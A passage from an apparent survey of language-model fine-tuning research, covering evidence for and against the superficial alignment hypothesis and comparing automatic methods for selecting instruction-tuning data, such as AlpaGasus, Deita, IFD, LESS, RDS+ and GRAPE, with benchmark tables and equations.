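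Lin and colleagues then tried to supply that start with a prompt called URIAL, which contains general rules for an assistant and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all. The answers open by engaging with the question, use numbered points where they help, and close with a summary. One declines to say how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and offers sympathy and advice instead.

The test of URIAL used GPT-4 to rate answers to 800 ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT to rate the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. With a plain template, the base Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90. With URIAL it averaged 4.33, close to the chat version's 4.47. On two stronger base models, URIAL beat their official assistants. Length bias can't explain the result for Llama-2-70B, because its URIAL answers averaged 171 words and the chat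 model's averaged 258. But GPT-4 may have given higher ratings for engagement and depth to answers in the style that URIAL's examples demonstrate.

### How far a prompt can replace fine-tuning

URIAL did less well on another benchmark, MT-Bench, where each conversation has two turns. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models, each prompted with URIAL, with their official assistants. The assistants had the higher average score in all nine pairs. The table shows five of the pairs, with URIAL's score first in each cell.

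| Base model | Lin and colleagues' average (1–5) | MT-Bench, first turn (1–10) | MT-Bench, second turn (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 4.63 / 4.44 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | – | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

URIAL outscored the official assistants on the first turn only with Mistral-7B v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did much worse on the second turn, partly because the examples in its prompt all have a single turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the 7.73 of its official assistant.

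The official assistants had gone through far more training than a small SFT run, so their lead doesn't show that a few examples work better in training than in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this separately by using the same sets of 3 to 4,000 examples for both prompting and fine-tuning. With high-quality examples, the two methods produced almost the same first-turn scores. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models did worse than the base model with no examples.

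Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its prompt. Lin and colleagues always chose the most likely token, and the URIAL software penalised repetition. With these settings and no examples, the base Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. This weakens the case for the prompt as a method but supports the hypothesis, since the base model could already follow many instructions. The fine-tuned version performed about equally well under every setting.

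Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the examples convey only style. They replaced each answer with one to a different question of the same type, which kept the style suitable but made the content wrong. These examples lowered Mistral-7B v0.2's score from 6.52 with no examples to 6.24, while examples with the correct answers raised it to 6.99. This suggests that content matters too, because suitable style alone didn't help. With answers to questions of a different type, the score fell to 4.13.

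### What keeps improving after the first hundred examples

Open-ended conversation is a favourable test for the hypothesis, because style counts for a lot in it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks with checkable answers: mathematics, coding, following precise instructions, and "multihop" questions that require combining two facts. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on between 100 examples and the whole of each training set, up to 10,000. Accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

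$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 5, doubling the data would raise accuracy by about 15% in relative terms. The law can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

To see what fine-tuning improved, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort Llama-3 models' wrong answers by type of error. The training responses broke each problem into smaller questions and gave the final answer after a marker. Errors in following this format had largely levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set. This is the clearest evidence that SFT improves more than style.

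However, the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more training. Every model trained for three epochs, so a model with ten times the examples also did about ten times the training. Kopiczko and colleagues got better reasoning from repeating 400 examples many times than from a single pass over 51,200, which suggests that extra passes over fewer examples could have produced some of the gain.

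Comparing datasets of equal size avoids this problem. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems and the maths model solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA model's responses in 84.4% of cases and the maths model's in 0.24%. An evaluation like LIMA's would therefore have favoured the less accurate model. On multihop questions, however, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model.

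In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. They trained only the output layer of base Llama-2 models to reproduce the token probabilities of the chat versions. This layer turns the model's internal representation of the text into a score for each possible next token. The layers that build the representation stayed frozen, so the model could learn to choose different words but not to process the text differently.

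This was enough to reproduce all of the chat models' gains on tests of toxic and unsafe responses. It reproduced 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers to misleading questions, but only 58% on GSM8K. The 7B model's GSM8K score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model.

For example, in one bakery problem, the model with the new output layer set out the steps as neatly as the chat model and found the right subtotals, $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894 instead of $694. The base model's top choice for the first digit of the total was also 8, and full alignment had changed it to 6. In a count like Lin and colleagues', this change is at most one shifted token among dozens, but the answer is wrong without it.

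This estimate of how much alignment is superficial depends on treating the output layer as the part of the model that holds style. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to define superficiality that way, and they found other changes to a base model that took less information and gave better results. The 58% is therefore what one restricted method recovered, not a fixed share of alignment that is style.

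### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several open models seemed to have nearly caught up with ChatGPT after fine-tuning on its outputs. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether such models had copied ChatGPT's abilities or only its style in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online and about 37,000 other ChatGPT examples, then fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of this data.

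About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The prompts excluded coding because crowd workers can't reliably judge it. Ratings soon stopped improving as imitation data was added, but they kept improving with larger base models.

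The manner had certainly transferred. When ChatGPT used a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the model trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. Two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt agreed on this only 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Accuracy did not follow, as the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, show:

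| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The test requires an exact match, so a chatty answer can fail even when it is right, and the drop after broad imitation doesn't prove that the models forgot facts. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the drop came from a conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. But the models showed no gain in knowledge, and their scores on coding and general academic questions did not improve either.

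Fine-tuning on the 6,000 factual questions closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. The questions resembled the test questions without duplicating them, so the model probably learned to answer briefly and in the expected form, using facts it already knew.

This study's findings mostly support the hypothesis, although people often cite it against the idea that fine-tuning is enough. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities and that fine-tuning helps extract the model's knowledge. The study does undermine the assumption that a model with a good style is a good assistant. Crowd workers without expert knowledge could not tell the difference, and GPT-4 as a judge showed the same trends.

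### New facts in the fine-tuning data

Training on a stronger model's answers could also do harm if they contain facts the student model has not learned. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

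They first measured what the base model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They divided the known facts into three groups, according to whether the most likely answer was always, sometimes or never right. They then built equally sized training sets of around 6,000 examples, with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on separate questions.

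The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they barely reduced its accuracy on other questions. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and that accuracy had fallen. With a training set of only unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8%. On facts that the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

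Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect with a linear model, where $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

If half the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. Accuracy did fall by 4.2 points between the best stopping point and the end of training, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

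Replacing the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know" removed this drop. At the best stopping point, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct ones from 43% to about 36%. The model had become more cautious, including about some things it knew.

Gekhman and colleagues take these results to support the claim that most knowledge comes from pretraining, but not the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style. Their best training set, made up of facts that the base model sometimes got right, led to 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for facts that it always got right. Both sets had the same format, so the choice of examples changed how well the model used its existing knowledge.

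In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, but questioned its explanation. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, the models' accuracy on other facts they had known fell by about 15 points. If the models were simply learning to guess, any unknown fact should do similar damage. To test this, the researchers taught a model the countries of invented places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. A million such facts cut accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic, and by no more than 4 when they were codes. This suggests that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

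Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the damage to about 2 points by penalising the model for moving away from the predictions it made early in fine-tuning. It still learned nearly as many of the new facts as before. So fine-tuning can add thousands of facts to a model without much harm to the old ones, which contradicts a strict reading of the hypothesis. But when they trained only the attention layers, which pass information between positions in the text, the model learned to answer in the required form and retained just 1% of the new facts. This result favours the hypothesis, because it shows that learning a format is at least partly separate from learning facts.

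Raghavendra and colleagues also used SFT to teach facts, training Llama-3-8B on direct questions about 100 news events from after its original training data ended. The base model's accuracy rose from 8% to 65% on these questions and from 12% to 37% on multihop questions that built on them. A version already fine-tuned for multihop reasoning rose from 32% to 81% and from 27% to 55%. The researchers conclude that multihop fine-tuning helps a model absorb new knowledge, but that version's gains of 49 and 28 points were about as large as the base model's 57 and 25.

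### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues think that much of this disagreement comes from the undefined terms, and they propose a definition based on the length of computer programs. A task $T$ has inputs $x$, drawn from a distribution $p$, and a function $S$ that scores each answer. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[S(x, P(x))\right]$$

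The complexity of the task at performance $\delta$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\left\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\right\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, since it has to understand language. It may be much shorter if it can call on a trained model with parameters $\theta$. Writing $P_\theta$ for a program with this access, the conditional complexity is

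$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\left\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\right\}$$

The model's parameters do not count towards the length. The difference between the two complexities is the information that the model contains about the task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful and complex tasks, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small even when $\delta$ is high.

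Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones, each of which sets an upper limit on the shortest length. Each program is a Python script that contains a prompt, a set of training examples or the weights of a small adapter, corresponding to the three readings. The programs use the model itself to compress the text. A token that the model gives a 50% probability takes one bit, and one that it gives 1% takes 6.6 bits. The number of bits comes from the same logarithm as the SFT loss, so examples that the model already predicts well add little to the program's length. Prompts worked best for very short programs, small training sets for medium ones, and adapters for long ones.

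Some very short programs worked well. Without adaptation, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to 72.2%, and a program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7B version's BLEU score, which is based on overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

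Post-training, the training that follows pretraining, greatly shortened the programs needed. The base Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3.1 megabytes to reach its best on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. For the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference to the scores. Part of this gain may reflect familiarity with the tests, because post-training included the training data for both benchmarks.

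### Does the formal version rescue the hypothesis?

The definition preserves the claim that pretraining supplies most of a model's ability, but it changes what the hypothesis is about. Zhou and colleagues claimed that alignment teaches style and not capability, whereas the new version concerns how much information a model needs to perform a task. That amount does not show whether the model is learning a style or a capability. A method for long division is not a style, yet it fits into a few hundred bytes, far less than a newspaper's full style guide.

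The change does resolve one dispute. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to imply that performance should level off after a few examples, and found that it doesn't. When the target score is stated explicitly, a little information can be enough for good performance, while the best performance may require much more. Even the largest training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used is only about 4 megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for the model. Their version of the hypothesis is therefore compatible with improvement over thousands of examples.

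That tolerance is also a weakness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial. They can only find upper limits on the length of the shortest program, so finding a short one supports the hypothesis, but failing to find one does not refute it. Their measure also ignores the data and computation used to find a program, so a 26-byte update counts as 26 bytes however long the search.

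Their own results include a case that looks far from superficial. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, that is enough space for a full retrained copy of the model. Post-training raised the score to 82.8%, which no program they tried on the base version matched.

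Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, stay closer to the original question by asking whether the base model could already produce the behaviour. Because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, they ask what it can produce in practice, within a limited number of attempts. They call it elicitation when training makes such behaviour more reliable, and creation when training brings new behaviour within reach. The boundary depends on how many attempts are allowed. A correct solution with a probability of 0.1% has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10 attempts but a 63% chance in 1,000. Li and Liu offer no standard way to measure this boundary.

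Their account also explains why the hypothesis might hold for one SFT dataset and fail for another. The loss only makes the example responses more likely, wherever they came from. If the base model could already have written those responses, SFT mostly makes it write them more often. If they come from a stronger model or a long search for solutions, they may contain steps that the base model would practically never produce, and SFT can then extend the model's abilities.

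## AlpaGasus and its successors: selecting good examples automatically

Automatic selection uses a score, rather than human curators such as the LIMA team, to choose training examples. A developer scores every example in a large collection, called the data pool, and trains only on the best. Removing bad responses should help, provided they receive low scores. The basic test is to compare the resulting model with one trained on a random baseline, a set of the same size drawn at random from the same pool.

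### How AlpaGasus filtered the Alpaca data

Many of the machine-written responses in Alpaca's 52,002 examples were wrong or irrelevant. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) each instruction with its response and asked it to rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored 4.5 or more, about 18% of the total, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and 13B on this subset with the same settings as Alpaca. Training the 7B model took 14 minutes, compared with 80 on the full dataset.

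GPT-4 compared the resulting models with Alpaca on 730 prompts from four test sets. It compared each pair of answers in both orders, because the order can bias LLM judges. AlpaGasus did better on all four sets at both sizes. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 of the prompts, and by majority vote AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

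A model trained on about 9,000 randomly chosen examples did clearly worse than AlpaGasus, so the gain did not come simply from using fewer examples. When Chen and colleagues lowered the threshold to 4.0, they kept 39,000 examples and the model was only about as good as the original Alpaca. Quantity still mattered among the examples that passed the stricter filter. Models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of them did worse than the model trained on all 9,229, although the larger set also meant more training.

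The benefit was much smaller on benchmarks with fixed answers. AlpaGasus beat Alpaca on three of the four, by less than one percentage point each. It lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where the 7B version scored 38.8%, compared with 40.9% for the model trained on the full dataset and 36.9% for a model trained on randomly chosen examples.

The filter also changed the mix of subjects. It kept 85 of the 718 programming-related examples, but would have kept about 127 at its average rate. AlpaGasus showed no advantage over Alpaca at coding, which Chen and colleagues attribute to this imbalance. The filter scores each example separately, so it doesn't account for how many examples of each subject remain.

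### Scores for difficulty, complexity and variety

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried direct grading on two other pools, and both times the selected examples produced a worse model than randomly chosen ones. One problem was that ChatGPT gave most examples similar scores when it graded them one at a time.

Liu and colleagues' own method, Deita, has ChatGPT compare several versions of the same example. They took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT make each instruction more complex five times in a row. "Name a fruit" might become "Name a fruit that grows in cold climates", and then "Name a fruit that grows in cold climates and explain how growers protect it from frost". ChatGPT scored the complexity of the original and its five rewrites together, which brought out small differences. They then trained a 7B model to predict these scores, so that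 they could score a large pool cheaply. They built a quality scorer in the same way, using responses that ChatGPT had rewritten to be more helpful, relevant, creative and detailed.

To keep the set varied, Deita works down the ranked pool and adds an example only if it differs enough from those already chosen. It measures difference as the distance $d$ between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If $S$ is the set chosen so far and $\tau$ is a threshold, the rule for adding example $e$ is

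$$\min_{s\in S} d(e,s) > \tau$$

A second request for a banana bread recipe would therefore probably fail, however high its score.

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) needs no outside grader. It compares how well a model predicts the response with and without the instruction. As Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, it is a ratio of two losses:

$$\text{IFD}(x,y)=\frac{L(y\mid x)}{L(y)}$$

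Here $L(y\mid x)$ is the average loss per token of response $y$ when the model sees instruction $x$, and $L(y)$ is the same loss without the instruction. If the instruction lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.0, the IFD is 0.5, and if it lowers the loss only to 1.8, the IFD is 0.9. The method first trains the model briefly on a small, varied sample, then scores the pool and keeps the examples with the highest IFD, on the theory that the model has most to learn from them. But a response unrelated to its instruction would also score close to 1, so a high IFD can indicate either a hard example or a faulty one.

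Liu and colleagues compared these scores by selecting 6,000 examples with each and fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on them. They ran the comparison on two pools. One held 300,000 examples from the training data of strong open models, and the other held 100,000 examples from older, more uneven datasets, with over half the examples coming from Alpaca.

| Basis of selection | MT-Bench, stronger pool | MT-Bench, weaker pool |
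|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Direct quality grading by ChatGPT | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Response length | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Deita complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Deita quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Selecting by Deita's scores worked best, but in the weaker pool, taking the longest responses worked almost as well as using its quality score. This is unsurprising, since the quality scorer learned from responses to which ChatGPT had added detail. The random baseline is also noisy. Random selection from the weaker pool scored 4.93 in this comparison but 4.34 in a separate experiment on variety, so a half-point gap in that pool's scores may be due to chance.

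### Scores that depend on a target task

Some methods ask which examples would help with a particular task, and therefore need samples of it. LESS, a method from 2024, uses gradients, which describe how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A small training step on an example $e$ moves the parameters against its gradient $g_e$. With a step of size $\eta$, the loss on a sample task $v$ changes by about

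$$\Delta L_v \approx -\eta\, g_v\cdot g_e$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $e$ lowers the loss on $v$. LESS estimates this at $N$ points during a short training run and adds up the results:

$$\text{Inf}(e,v)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\eta_i\cos\left(g_v^{(i)},g_e^{(i)}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a model has two parameters and the task's gradient is (1, 0). An example with gradient (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6, so training on it should help. One with gradient (−0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of −0.8, so training on it should make the model worse at the task. In practice, LESS replaces the example's gradient with the update the training algorithm would make, and saves memory by using LoRA and compressing the results.

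A cheaper approach is to choose examples that resemble the sample tasks. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, call their version RDS+. They pass each example through the model they plan to train and average its internal representations of the tokens, weighted by position, to get a vector $h$. The score is then

$$\text{sim}(e,v)=\cos\left(h(e),h(v)\right)$$

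The method goes through the sample tasks in turn, each time selecting the remaining example most similar to that task. With 100 sample tasks and a budget of 10,000 examples, it selects 100 examples for each task.

### Instruction backtranslation: more data helps after filtering

Curation can also turn ordinary web text into instruction data. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples to predict an instruction from its response, then used it to write an instruction that each of 502,133 web passages might answer. Given a passage about historical diamond cuts, for example, the model wrote a request to list the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era.

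Some of the guessed instructions were poor, and many passages made poor answers. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned another copy of LLaMA on the 3,200 examples, this time to answer instructions, and had it rate every new pair on a 5-point scale. They trained an improved model on the best pairs and had that model rate the whole pool again. In this second rating, 41,821 pairs scored at least 4.5.

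The filtering decided whether additional data was useful. When the researchers trained a 7B model on unfiltered pairs, adding more of them did not improve its win rate against text-davinci-003. With filtered pairs the win rate kept rising, and neither the 7B model nor a 65B model had levelled off at 40,000. They summarise the growth as

$$w=\alpha\log N+C$$

where $w$ is the win rate, $N$ is the number of examples and $C$ is a constant. The slope $\alpha$ was 6.95 for their filtered data and 1.99 for Alpaca, so each doubling added about 3.5 times as much to the win rate.

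Response length probably doesn't explain the result, because the filtered responses were slightly shorter on average than the unfiltered ones (1,663 characters compared with 1,722). The comparison therefore shows the value of filtering more clearly than LIMA's, where the filter removed every short answer. Li and colleagues point out that the result also weakens the idea that a few thousand good examples teach a model everything SFT can.

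The filter did not need to be accurate. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs and judged 20% of them to be high quality. Of the pairs the improved model selected from this sample, 52% were good, and it found 44% of all the good ones. GPT-4 did much better: 88% of its selections were good, and it found 92% of the good pairs. Raising the share of good pairs from 20% to 52% was apparently enough to make adding more data useful. But web pairs alone did not outperform the same number of human-written examples, and the best results came from combining the two.

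### Two tests against random selection

Raw web text leaves a lot of room for improvement through selection, but most developers start with better data. In 2024, two teams tested whether selection still helped with better starting data.

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on two pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of users' exchanges with ChatGPT. They chose 10,000 examples at a time, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B on them, and averaged each model's scores on benchmarks for reasoning, mathematics, coding, knowledge and following instructions. For comparison, they drew five random sets from each pool.

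That makes 24 combinations of method, model and pool. The selected data beat all five random sets in 5 of them and did worse than all five in 10. If the methods were no better or worse than random selection, each outcome would occur about one time in six, or 4 times in 24. The methods therefore beat every random set about as often as expected by chance, and lost to every one more often.

Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their significance test mixed scores from benchmarks of very different difficulty and would easily have missed a small gain. They also removed LESS's main advantage by giving it a random sample of the pool as its target instead of samples of the test tasks.

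Variety explains part of the pattern. The instructions IFD selected from OpenHermes were very short, averaging 42 tokens. Dividing the pool into clusters and taking the highest-scoring examples from each improved the average in six of eight cases. ZIP, the most successful method on WildChat, selects a set that is hard to compress, and therefore has little repetition, without considering the quality of individual examples. A random sample also preserves the variety of its pool, and drawing one takes almost no computation.

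Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, used smaller pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples and included methods that rely on outside graders. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on sets chosen by AlpaGasus grading, IFD, Deita or response length. On AlpacaEval, with a correction for length, only Deita consistently beat the random baseline. Rankings also changed with the size of the set. On Dolly, a human-written pool of 15,000, IFD was the best method for choosing 5,000 examples and the worst for choosing 10,000. The ranking at 10,000 deserves little weight because any two sets of that size drawn from 15,000 share at least 5,000 examples.

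Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that none of the methods had selected, and these usually did worst. So the methods tend to find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample includes enough of them to be competitive.

Selection can also cost more than it saves. For the Alpaca pool, the estimated cost of selection was about $13 with GPT-3.5 grading, $34 with Deita and $111 with IFD, compared with about $16 to train on the whole dataset. The usual argument that selection makes a single training run cheaper therefore often fails at this scale, though a developer who reuses the selected set many times might still recover the expense.

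### Choosing 10,000 examples from 5.8 million

Ivison and colleagues extended the comparison to a pool of 5.8 million examples assembled from the source datasets of Tülu 2, an open assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. They selected 10,000 examples for each of seven benchmarks, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on each set, and averaged the seven scores. They repeated this with a random 200,000-example subset of the pool. "Balanced" random selection takes equal numbers from each source dataset where possible.

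| Method | Average, 200,000 pool | Average, 5.8 million pool |
|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| Similarity by a separate embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – |
| Random, balanced | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Random, unbalanced | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |

LESS has no score for the full pool because calculating the gradients would have taken too much compute. The researchers ran each selection method once and averaged three runs for the random baselines, but the 9-point lead of RDS+ is too large to be noise.

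IFD and selection by highest loss did worse with the larger pool, even though it contains everything in the smaller one. This is probably because 10,000 examples are the top 5% of 200,000 but only the top 0.17% of 5.8 million. Examples with such extreme loss or IFD may more often be garbled or have a mismatched response than be usefully difficult. Selection by similarity to a sample task is probably less vulnerable, because a faulty example is unlikely to be the closest match to a well-formed one.

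RDS+ also used sample questions similar to those in each test, which IFD and random selection did not have, so it could select step-by-step reasoning for a mathematics benchmark and code for a programming benchmark. Its score therefore measures relevance at least as much as quality, and an accurate, clear and well-written example may not help with a particular task.

The researchers partly tested this by choosing one training set for all seven benchmarks and varying the sample tasks used to select it. With 326,000 examples from the same pool, RDS+ averaged 50.9 when it used samples of the benchmarks, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection. Using WildChat conversations instead gave an average of 47.8, barely above random, while prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, gave 50.4. Ivison and colleagues take this as evidence that a good set of sample tasks can help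 select data that also works on unseen tasks.

Their next experiment casts doubt on that conclusion. With Llama 3.1 8B and 939,000 examples from a newer pool, RDS+ scored 76.1 when benchmark samples guided the selection and 67.3 when Arena Hard prompts did. Balanced random selection scored 74.7. The advantage of RDS+ seems to depend heavily on how well the sample tasks match the tests.

When a developer does know the target, selection can be worth the computation at this scale. A model trained on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+ matched one trained on all 5.8 million. Even with the computation for selection included, RDS+ was more efficient than random selection at roughly 326,000 examples, but not at smaller sizes.

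### Responses that suit the base model

Relevance concerns the match between an example and a task. An example may also suit one base model better than another. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose a method called GRAPE, which keeps the instructions fixed and chooses among several responses to each. If the candidate responses to instruction $x$ are $y_1,\dots,y_J$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the base model gives them, GRAPE keeps

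$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y_j}\ p_\theta(y_j\mid x)$$

For example, three models might solve an equation correctly but use different steps and wording. GRAPE keeps the solution to which the base model assigns the highest probability.

The researchers tested this on 350,400 instructions with about 1.03 million responses from the published training data of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. With Llama 3.1 8B, GRAPE averaged 35.9, compared with 32.8 for training on a random response to each instruction and 34.2 for training on all the responses. The opposite choice, the least likely response, apparently gave 30.8, although the paper's table labels that row "Highest". GRAPE also had the highest average with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. These averages count AlpacaEval twice, with and without a correction for length, but with Llama, GRAPE still beats all three alternatives when AlpacaEval is excluded.

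A separate experiment on reasoning suggests that the common practice of copying the strongest available teacher is not always best. Zhang and colleagues collected solutions from several models and removed those with wrong final answers. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.7 when trained on the solutions GRAPE chose, compared with 42.9 when trained only on solutions from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest teacher. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 41.5 compared with 38.8.

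This preference for likely responses agrees with Harada and colleagues' finding that low perplexity on the training text predicts successful fine-tuning. IFD instead favours responses that remain hard to predict, but it is mostly used to choose which instructions enter the training set, whereas GRAPE is used to choose responses to instructions already in it. A difficult problem with a solution in familiar terms could meet both criteria.

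Responses can also be too familiar to the model. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions from a fine-tuned version of itself, it averaged 29.4, well below the 36.8 from the original dataset. They attribute the drop to less varied solutions. A response has to be familiar enough for the model to learn from easily, but still contain something the model would not reliably produce.

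### Examples that help with other examples

A base model can also test an example by using it as a demonstration in a prompt. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, measure how much this reduces the difficulty of related tasks, which they call probes. For a candidate example $a$ and a probe with instruction $x_b$ and response $y_b$, the in-context influence is

$$\text{ICI}(a\to b)=\text{IFD}(y_b\mid x_b)-\text{IFD}(y_b\mid a,x_b)$$

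If an example about a shop discount lowers the IFD of a sales-tax problem from 0.8 to 0.7, its influence on that probe is 0.1. The example's final score is a weighted average over several probes, with more weight on those least similar to it, so that it gets little credit for helping with a near copy of itself. The method then skips examples too similar to ones it has already chosen.

Han and Huang trained models on a selected 10% of each of two datasets and had an LLM judge compare each model with one trained on the full dataset. A score of 1 means the two were equal. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method scored higher than IFD on one dataset (1.215 to 1.198) and lower on the other (1.169 to 1.186). With Mistral-7B, it was slightly ahead of IFD on both. When they removed either of the two steps that ensure variety, their method fell below IFD in all four comparisons. Its small lead therefore seems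 to depend on variety as well as influence.

The main comparisons have no random baseline, so they do not show whether the method would have passed the 2024 tests. In a smaller medical experiment that does include one, models trained on the selected 30% of the data beat those trained on a random 30% in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 19.7 points.

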